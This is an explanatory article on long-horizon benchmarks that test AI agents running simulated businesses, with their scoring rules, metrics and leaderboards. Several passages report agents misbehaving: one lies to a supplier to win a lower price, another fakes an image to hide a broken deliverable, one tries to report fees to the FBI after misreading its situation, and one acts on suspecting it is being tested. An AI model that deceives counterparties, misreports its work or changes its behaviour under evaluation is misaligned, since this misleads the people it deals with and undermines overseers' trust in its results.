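# Long-horizon evaluation of autonomous AI agents under shifting demand, supplier failure and competing agents

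## What does it mean to test an AI agent over a long horizon?

A long-horizon evaluation keeps an AI system at work for months of simulated time, or days of real time, and scores the result at the end. For example, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), by Fan, Shen and colleagues, gives the system ¥100,000, a merchant account on a simulated Chinese online marketplace and one calendar year. The system must work out which goods sell, bargain with suppliers, stock as many as four shops, set prices, ship orders, absorb returns and keep enough cash to pay its running costs. Nobody tells it along the way whether a purchase was wise. The main score is the value of the system's assets on the last day.

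Businesses suit this sort of test because profit provides a built-in measure. It is hard to tell whether one price cut in March was right when its effects mix with those of a hundred other decisions, but Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Business Arena* that the final profit still reflects the combined outcome. They also argue for using a simulated shop rather than a real one, because mistakes in a live business waste real capital and can mislead customers, and nobody could hold the market constant while a second system ran the shop through the same year.

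### Agents, harnesses and runs

The system under test is an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can act repeatedly without a person approving each step. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, so it needs tools to do things like send an email or change a price. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools based on its task and what has happened so far. On each pass through the loop, software sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the recent history. The model replies with a request, and the software carries it out in the simulated shop, adds the result to the history and starts the next pass.

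That software is the harness. It also manages the agent's memory and controls what the model sees at each step, which is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A score therefore measures the two together. Harnesses range from very plain to elaborate. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) provides little more than a working folder and tools for running commands and for reading and editing files. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests each model both in a minimal loop and in a harness with its own planning, memory and code execution.

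A run is one agent's pass through an evaluation, from the start until the evaluation finishes or the agent goes bankrupt. In CEO-Bench, a run ends on day 500 or when cash falls below zero, whichever comes first. Some evaluations also end a run when the agent stops acting. E-Commerce Bench does this after three turns in a row without a tool call.

### What counts as a long horizon

"Horizon" refers both to how long a run lasts and to how far apart a decision and its consequences can be. Neither has a single natural unit. Wang and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), hours on the clock, changes to outside systems, participating agents and sessions. These measures can differ widely for the same run. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions over 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting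 for a colleague's reply. Its only changes to outside systems were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failure can also stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log may reflect trouble rather than a demanding task. Wang and colleagues therefore define a long-horizon task without step counts, as one where success depends on remembering, keeping linked decisions consistent, or recovering from setbacks over many interactions.

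The gap between decision and consequence is easier to see in a business that makes investments. In the *CEO Arena* market (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), stock takes five to ten days to arrive and extra capacity takes three to seven weeks. The largest research project costs $75,000 up front and has a median duration of 150 days. An agent that starts one on day 400 of 500 will most likely run out of time before it finishes, and unfinished projects add nothing to the score. Which decisions are good therefore depends on how long the test runs and how much of it is left.

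### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, divides tasks into episodic and continuing ones, and Fan and colleagues apply the same division to agents. An episodic task has a defined end at which the evaluator judges success. For example, an agent repairing a reported software fault edits the code, and the project's own tests then pass or fail. A continuing task, such as running a shop, has no goal that ends it, so the evaluator can only look at the results accumulated by the time the test stops.

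An episodic task can occupy an agent for days, so length does not distinguish it from a business simulation. According to *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test with twenty vending machines, most long benchmarks extend the work towards a goal, while a business simulation fixes a span of calendar time in which costs accrue whether or not the agent acts. An idle agent in a simulated shop pays rent every day and lets the stock run out, whereas an idle agent in an episodic task just leaves the problem unsolved.

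A simulated year does stop, of course, and somebody has to decide what the leftovers are worth. The rules vary more than one might expect. CEO-Bench counts only cash. Vending-Bench values unsold goods at the wholesale price the agent paid, so filling the storeroom on the last day costs nothing; in CEO Arena the same purchase would lose roughly 70% of the money, because stock counts at a low liquidation price. Two agents with identical habits could look prudent under one rule and careless under the other. (Several of these papers also call a single run an "episode", although the task is a continuing one. Here the word is "run" throughout.)

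### Changing environments, seeds and reference policies

A test environment is changing, or non-stationary, if its rules of demand, cost or competition shift during the run. Random variation under a fixed rule doesn't count. If a shop draws about twenty customers a day under such a rule, an agent that watches for long enough will learn it. In CEO Arena, the market is in one of four phases and has a one-in-sixty chance each day of moving to another. One phase cuts total demand by 10% and makes customers more sensitive to price, while another raises demand by 35% and makes them care more about service. The agent cannot see the current phase. It sees market indexes that are a week old, and what it learned in one phase misleads it in the next. The market therefore changes from the agent's point of view, even though the odds of a switch are fixed and the system as a whole is, strictly speaking,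 stationary.

Because so much changes during a run, comparing two agents requires keeping some conditions the same. It helps to reuse the seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random events, so that both runs can face the same ones. But if every random event draws on one stream of numbers, a single extra action early on shifts every later draw, and the two runs soon face different events. Chen and colleagues therefore give different parts of their simulator separate random number generators. Under a given seed, an agent that pays for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order whatever else it has done.

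A seed fixes the simulated world but not the agent's decisions, which can differ between runs because language models choose their words partly at random. Repeating a seed shows how much the agent's behavior varies, while changing the seed shows how much the results depend on the world. Yan and colleagues do both, using three seeds and two more runs on one of them.

Final wealth is also hard to judge without a standard, because doubling the starting sum is a better result in a harsh market than in a generous one. Evaluators therefore compare an agent's result with that of a reference policy, a fixed strategy that is usually a simple program. The reference policy in CEO Arena does not respond to its rivals. It keeps catalogue prices, reorders up to fixed stock levels and spends the same small amounts each day on development, advertising, reliability and support, pausing development and advertising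 if cash runs low.

How to interpret a comparison with a reference policy depends on what information the policy uses. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an "oracle" that reads simulator fields hidden from the agents, so a gap between agent and oracle partly measures the value of that information. The expert-designed strategies in Business Arena use only what an agent could see, which makes them a better guide to what was achievable. Even a policy with no extra information can benefit from prior testing. Yan and colleagues chose theirs from 24 candidates after trying each in three 500-day markets, while an agent starts its run with no rehearsal.

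### The context window and notes outside it

A language model has no running memory of its own work. At each step, it can use only the text that the harness includes in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

A year of shopkeeping does not fit in the 128,000-token context window that Fan and colleagues allow every model. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 finished their year in 432 turns, each of which added about 1,058 tokens of requests and results, for a total of about 457,000 tokens, or three and a half windows. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns and lost nearly nineteen windows' worth of history. A larger window would only postpone the problem, and models tend to use long texts less well even before the window is full.

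Harnesses therefore use different rules to discard text. In most experiments, Vending-Bench shows the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens. Once the transcript passes 120,000 tokens, E-Commerce Bench deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000. CEO-Bench and CEO Arena clear the whole conversation at the start of each simulated week.

The agent carries forward only what it wrote down. In CEO Arena, each agent keeps a file, MEMORY.md, and the harness loads its first 40,000 characters into every new week together with a factual briefing. E-Commerce Bench lets the agent store at most twenty notes. Suppose a supplier accepts a low price in February. The agent records the price, the harness later deletes the negotiation, and in June the agent reads the note and bases its next opening offer on that price. Without the note, it would have to start bargaining afresh or search whatever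 records the simulator keeps. Those records can be extensive, as in CEO-Bench's business database of 19 tables, but they hold only transactions. The reasons for a decision, the plan it belonged to and the suspicion that a supplier is lying are kept only if the agent has noted them.

Keeping notes also carries a risk, because an agent can reread an error in them every week and may take it as established fact. The standing instructions in CEO Arena warn agents that their memory is fallible and tell them to keep plans they have not carried out separate from results they have seen.

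### Four pressures, and the main evaluations

This reference covers four pressures that make a long run hard. One is changing demand. Goods that sold in winter go unsold in spring, and past sales, the agent's best evidence, become outdated.

Suppliers can also be unreliable. They may raise prices, deliver late, drop products or take the agent's money and cheat it, and the agent usually finds out after it has paid. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, added adversarial suppliers when it extended the test to a full year in Vending-Bench 2 (2025).

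Rivals are other agents that compete for the same customers and respond to what the tested agent does. A price cut, for example, may work only until a rival matches it. The competitor in CEO-Bench fits this definition only loosely, because it is a programmed mechanism that raises customers' expectations, partly on a schedule and partly in response to the agent's improvements. In CEO Arena, the competitors are other AI models that make their own plans. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) places one coffee roaster among background agents of fixed types.

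The last pressure is dependence on services or skills that others supply. An agent may buy from a service agent, which offers work or goods to other agents. It may also load a skill, a package of instructions, often with scripts, for performing a kind of task. In both cases, the agent often commits before it can check the quality, so it must rely on reputation, a record of past conduct that helps predict whether the supplier will perform. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace* to study markets in which agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses.

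This line of research began in February 2025, when Backlund and Petersson put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. At least ten business simulations appeared between the first version of *RetailBench* in March 2026 and AutoVend in October.

| Evaluation | First released | Setting and length | Pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues | October 2025 | Market of customer and business agents; short exchanges that end in a transaction | Dependence on other agents' services |
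| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | 2025 | One vending machine, one year | Suppliers that may cheat; rivals in a separate "Arena" version |
| RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues | March 2026 | One supermarket, 180 days | Demand and supply that move with the news; suppliers whose price and quality change |
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | June 2026 | Software start-up, 500 days | Drifting demand; a programmed competitor that reacts |
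| CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues | June 2026 | Coffee roaster in an economy of several kinds of agent | Other agents in the same market |
| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | July 2026 | Online reseller that holds no stock, 365 days | Demand taken from real sales histories; supplier price changes, delistings and delays |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues | August 2026 | Cross-border wholesale shop, day by day to a fixed end | Shifting demand; supplier disruptions; rivals that reprice |
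| E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues | August 2026 | Up to four online shops, 365 days | Shifting demand; supplier fraud and supply shocks |
| CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues | September 2026 | Eight firms in one market, 500 days | Changing demand; AI rivals |

The last column lists each pressure but not its strength. In MerchantBench, supplier problems are random and temporary, and an agent can cope by checking often and switching products. In E-Commerce Bench, roughly a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent, so the agent has to judge which suppliers to trust before it pays.

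## What do single-task benchmarks leave out?

Most benchmarks for AI agents set one job and grade the result, and some now take the job from paid professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine industries, and industry experts grade the agent's work. In one task, the agent is the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs for the crew at each venue. The plan requires knowledge of the trade, and another technician can check it against the brief. Single-task tests are good at measuring whether an agent can turn a clear request into work that passes inspection.

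The newest GDPval scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which replaces OpenAI's expert grades with blind comparisons between pairs of deliverables. The firm converts wins and losses into Elo ratings. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so their order means little. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. Older ratings aren't comparable with these because Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September.

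Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures more directly whether a client would have accepted the work, which an Elo rating cannot show. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, each with a brief, input files and the deliverable the freelancer produced. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them think a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

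When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise may come from changes to the setup, since the evaluators also moved to stronger harnesses, added a second agent that criticizes each draft, and raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

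In both tests the agent's involvement ends at delivery. Scale Labs left out projects that require contact with the client and projects whose success shows only over time, such as search-engine optimization. This made grading feasible but removed the work in which an agent has to deal with the consequences of its decisions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole jobs. Snorkel AI describes the 122 professional workflows in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* as "long-horizon", and the best agent passes 45.9% of them, but these too are separate tasks with a result to check at the end.

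### A long task in a world that stands still

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is the time horizon of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a given chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR times human experts on each task, runs each model about eight times per task, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

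P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have an 80% horizon of only three.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary from April, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic and others have since released stronger models, so the longest horizon is very likely higher now. The estimates seem fairly stable, since the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error when METR re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

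METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original time-horizon tasks all involved software or research. This limitation matters a good deal in other fields. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as tasks take humans longer. If anything it rises slightly, so a time horizon cannot summarize those results.

Even within software, the horizon measures hours of work, but a business also has to get through calendar time. Someone who spends fifteen minutes a day on a vending machine works about 91 hours over a year. Each session can be easy, and the difficulty comes from what customers, suppliers and rivals do between sessions. A 91-hour programming job may demand far more skill without requiring any response to changes like these.

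### After the delivery

Single-task benchmarks leave out consequences that appear only after the test ends. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, because of poor quality or broken conventions. The tests check whether the code works now, not how hard it will be for someone to extend later. An agent that runs a business for a year is in a similar position to the maintainers, because it has to deal with the effects of its own earlier shortcuts.

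Plans can also become outdated during a task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that keeps using the column names it learned at the start after somebody has renamed the columns. Some of its queries then fail, which reveals the problem, but others return wrong answers without warning. In another example, an agent forgets to filter deleted records out of an intermediate table, and every later report that uses the table gives figures that are too high. A test that ended once the table was built would count only one small mistake, because it would not include those reports.

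Short tests capture only some of the ways other people react to an agent. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a simulated customer replies to the agent, which can issue refunds or change bookings. But the customer cannot switch to another company the next month, and no competing airline responds if the agent becomes generous with refunds.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at that error rate, and 138 steps if it gets each one right 99.5% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent can finish half the time, so a small improvement per step can look like a large increase in time horizon.

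The formula assumes that every error makes the task fail, but agents can often recover. An agent that sees a command fail, for example, can correct it and try again. If the agent above repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%.

One error can also lead to others, because an agent builds on its own earlier output. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, long before it showed. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study covers only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

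If an agent makes the same number of mistakes overall but they cluster in a few runs, more of its runs will be free of errors. But success becomes less likely when the error rate rises during a run, or when one mistake makes the next harder to repair.

The formula fits a business even less well. Every shop places some bad orders in a year, and a single one costs money but doesn't stop the shop from trading. The loss does affect later months, though. A shop can't spend cash tied up in unsold umbrellas on sun hats in May, and the smaller profit that month limits its order for June.

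### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may also have to do the same job repeatedly. Researchers use pass@1 for the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three runs, is 12.5% for the first and 50% for the second. An employer could give the second agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check the first one's work every time. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single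 runs on retail tasks but in all eight runs only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, the eight-run figure would have been 2%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether this kind of reliability has improved along with capability. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed data formats. Their twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to these disturbances, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and the severity of any rule-breaking. The overall score, which excludes the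 severity of rule-breaking, rose moderately over two years on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Most models handled tool failures well, but some had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models predicted their own success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent handle money.

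The measure of consistency in outcomes can fall when an agent improves. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a task the agent always fails scores 1, just like a task it always solves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04. Some of the flat trend may therefore reflect models that have become good enough to succeed sometimes. Their inconsistency is still a problem for people who depend on them, but it doesn't mean the models have stopped improving.

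### What changes as tasks get longer

To test the effect of task length, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a human would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the plainer harness, average pass@1 was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two length groups, and 52.1% on the longest.

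The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. As tasks got longer, a partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may require four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may require 15 to 25.

Their data also depart from simple compounding in both directions. As a rough approximation, they treat a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, but it solved only 22%. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of short tasks, which predicts 74% on long ones, but it solved 85%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to agents persisting in their errors. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, and the experiment does not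 separate the two explanations.

The second harness gave agents a notepad, which helped none of the ten models on tasks longer than half an hour and made six of them worse. We can probably infer little from this about a simulated year, which is far too long to fit in the context window.

Wang, Bai and colleagues controlled task length more tightly. They began with a basic task and either inserted steps that even a perfect agent could not skip or joined several tasks into one, so that each longer set contained the shorter one. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and compared GPT-5-mini with Claude 4 Sonnet in all four settings. Performance dropped sharply beyond a certain length, very early for websites and later for databases and operating systems. If every step were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the largest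 drop would come at the start. A later sharp drop suggests another cause, perhaps that the added steps are harder or that the agent loses track of an early instruction.

An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types. It attributed 72.5% to problems during the work, such as bad plans, misread instructions and unnoticed changes in the environment, and the rest to limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator, but the comparison covered only 40 failed runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But the breakdown in their main text is by domain and does not show how the mix changes with length.

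In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tries to derive a law from such curves, but the measurements are more trustworthy than the law. They come from 10,664 runs of nine older or smaller models on synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain from node to node, choosing its own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time over two and four steps, 87% of the time over eight and 13% over sixteen. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each rate comes from only 15 runs. The decline isn't always smooth. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded more often over sixteen steps (33%) than over four (7%).

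Across the longer runs, the accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On the simpler tasks, Mittal also gave models a shortened history, and their success fell faster as tasks got longer than it did with the full history. Harnesses that delete old text to save space may cause the same faster decline.

The extrapolation starts from an average per-step reliability of 0.61. Mittal projects a success rate of 42% on eight-step benchmark tasks and 24% on hundred-step production work. These figures are no guide to how agents perform in production, because they weren't measured and don't follow from the stated formula. 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could give a flatter decline, but Mittal describes no such calculation.

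### The case for short tests

Short tests have practical advantages over a simulated year. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their whole study cost $80 to $120, or about half a cent per run. At that price they could repeat every task and put a margin of error on each score. The cause of a failure is also easier to find in ten tool calls than in two thousand. Short tests can check basic skills that an agent needs to run a shop, such as reading an invoice.

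A program can often check the answer to a short task, and mistakes in the test itself are much easier to find than a wrong rule in a simulated economy. Rabanser and colleagues could leave out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Some one-off tasks are hard to grade, though. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human graders' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the 3D model was malformed. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, however, so it could still help track progress.

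If short tests rank agents in the same order as long ones, a buyer who only wants the best agent could skip the long ones. The results of Khanal and colleagues allow a modest check:

| Model | pass@1, tasks up to 5 minutes | pass@1, tasks of 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
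| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Short tasks separate strong models from weak ones well enough, but they are much less useful for distinguishing models of similar strength, which buyers usually have to choose between. The top four are within two points of each other on short tasks, less than the margin of error, but GLM-4.5 Air is 16 points behind MiniMax M2.5 on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B look equal in the first column but are 20 points apart in the second.

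Making a test longer does not always make it better at telling models apart. In experiments by Wang, Bai and colleagues, the gap between the two models narrowed once tasks passed the breaking point, because both models were failing. This happened in every setting except the simulated robots.

Khanal and colleagues' longest tasks allowed at most 70 steps, in a setting with no customers or rivals, so a correlation of 0.8 in that setting is weak evidence about how agents would perform over a year of trading. CEO-Bench's 50-day test is a closer comparison because it keeps the same business and shortens the time the agent has to run it.

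## How does a year-long business simulation work?

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The agent's goal is to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. Its instructions give it a name (Charles Paxton), an employer, an email address and a storage room elsewhere in the city, and state that nobody at the company will help.

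An agent that does nothing will fail, because its starting cash covers only 250 days of the year's $730 in fees. A run ends early once an agent has gone more than 10 consecutive days without paying, so an idle agent's run would end around day 261.

### Finding stock and selling it

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. Its inbox refreshes at night, so a round of bargaining usually takes at least a day. Language models play the suppliers, a choice that some people dispute. The agent then pays for an order, and when the goods arrive the simulator adds them to the storage inventory. To sell them, the agent has to move them into the machine, set prices, and restock before the popular products run out. Card payments reach its bank account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it.

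Equations stand in for the customers. In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson gave each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The simulator then adjusts for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. In rough form,

expected sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × season × weather × variety.

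Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a drink sells 10 cans a day at its reference price of $2.50 and has an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.75, cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. On a hot Saturday, with a weekday factor of 1.2 and a weather factor of 1.1, the machine would still sell about 11. The agent sees the sales but not these factors, so it might conclude that customers don't mind the higher price.

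A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens, and the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. At that rate, 20,000 tokens cost $2, the same as the daily fee for the location.

Andon Labs also reports an average of 60 to 100 million tokens "in output" per run, but this figure probably includes the history that the model rereads at every step. If all of these tokens were output, the charge of $100 per million would come to $6,000 to $10,000, as much as many good models have left at the end, and the average message would be more than 16,000 tokens long.

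Only the bank balance counts towards the score. Unsold goods add nothing, unlike in the first version, and cash left in the machine presumably doesn't count either. A sensible agent therefore runs down its stock in the last few weeks and empties the cash box before the final day.

### Why purchase prices matter so much

Suppose a can sells for $2.75. An agent that buys cans for $2.40 earns $0.35 on each and has to sell six a day to cover the fee. An agent that buys them for $0.60 earns $2.15 on each and has to sell only one. At 20 cans a day, the first agent makes $5 a day after the fee and the second makes $41. Over a year, the first makes $1,825 and the second makes $14,965, even though the machine, customers and sale price are the same.

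An agent with a cheap supplier also has more freedom to set prices. The second agent could drop its price to $2.25 to attract more customers and still earn $1.65 a can, while the first would lose $0.15 on each one.

Purchase prices also vary widely in actual runs. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an agent built on Grok 4.7 had a wholesaler that charged $2.55 for soft drinks. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 a soda, then found a supplier willing to charge $1.00. If every drink sold for $2.75, covering the daily fee would take ten sales at the $2.55 purchase price and two at either of the lower ones. This comparison is rough because the drinks may have been different sizes.

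The Opus agent got its lower price by lying. It told the new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, a discounted price the current supplier had refused to give. The score does not distinguish dishonest bargaining from good bargaining, so a high balance can reflect either.

### The first version, and how its agents failed

The first Vending-Bench, in 2025, mainly tested coherence, meaning whether an agent keeps acting sensibly towards its goal over thousands of steps, none of them difficult. The agent kept records in a notepad and simple databases, and it instructed a second agent to do physical work such as restocking. A run lasted at most 2,000 messages.

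Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, followed by o3-mini with $907. One person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Failures often began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that an order had arrived when it was still on its way, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It decided to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Other agents forgot their orders or stopped calling their tools properly. Agents rarely recovered after failing in these ways.

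Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when an agent's context window filled up and when the agent failed. This suggests that agents probably don't collapse suddenly when the harness starts discarding old messages. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, because an agent keeps losing text every day after the window fills.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and makes the business harder to run. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines. It also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders and explained the scoring more clearly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a separate version, several agents run competing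 machines at the same location.

### The scores so far

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, a gap smaller than Astra's $1,074 margin of error. The table combines the November figures with scores that Andon Labs published in September. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the full ranking, which the table does not reproduce.

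| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
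| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $8,314 |

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. They also tend to buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Fable 5.2 lacked the second trait. 新智元, citing Andon Labs, reports that the model placed only small orders, and so missed wholesale discounts, and that it bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. For the soda bought at $1.00 in the earlier example, paying 40% more would cut the profit per can from $1.75 to $1.35. The model also had trouble with its memory.

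Fable 5.2 was cautious partly because it had inferred that it was in a test. It even recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it inferred that this might be a trap. That inference was partly correct, since version 2 does include dishonest suppliers and refund demands, but it seems to have helped little. Andon Labs considers this caution only one cause of the low score.

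Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. Grok has improved much more steadily, from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

Andon Labs reports that a simulated year costs $104 in model provider fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. These fees are real money and are not deducted from the agent's simulated account. Astra made $1,087 more in simulated profit than Sol but cost about $700 more to run.

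### How good could a strategy be?

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Epoch AI uses this figure to argue that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. The best score is now about 26% of that estimate.

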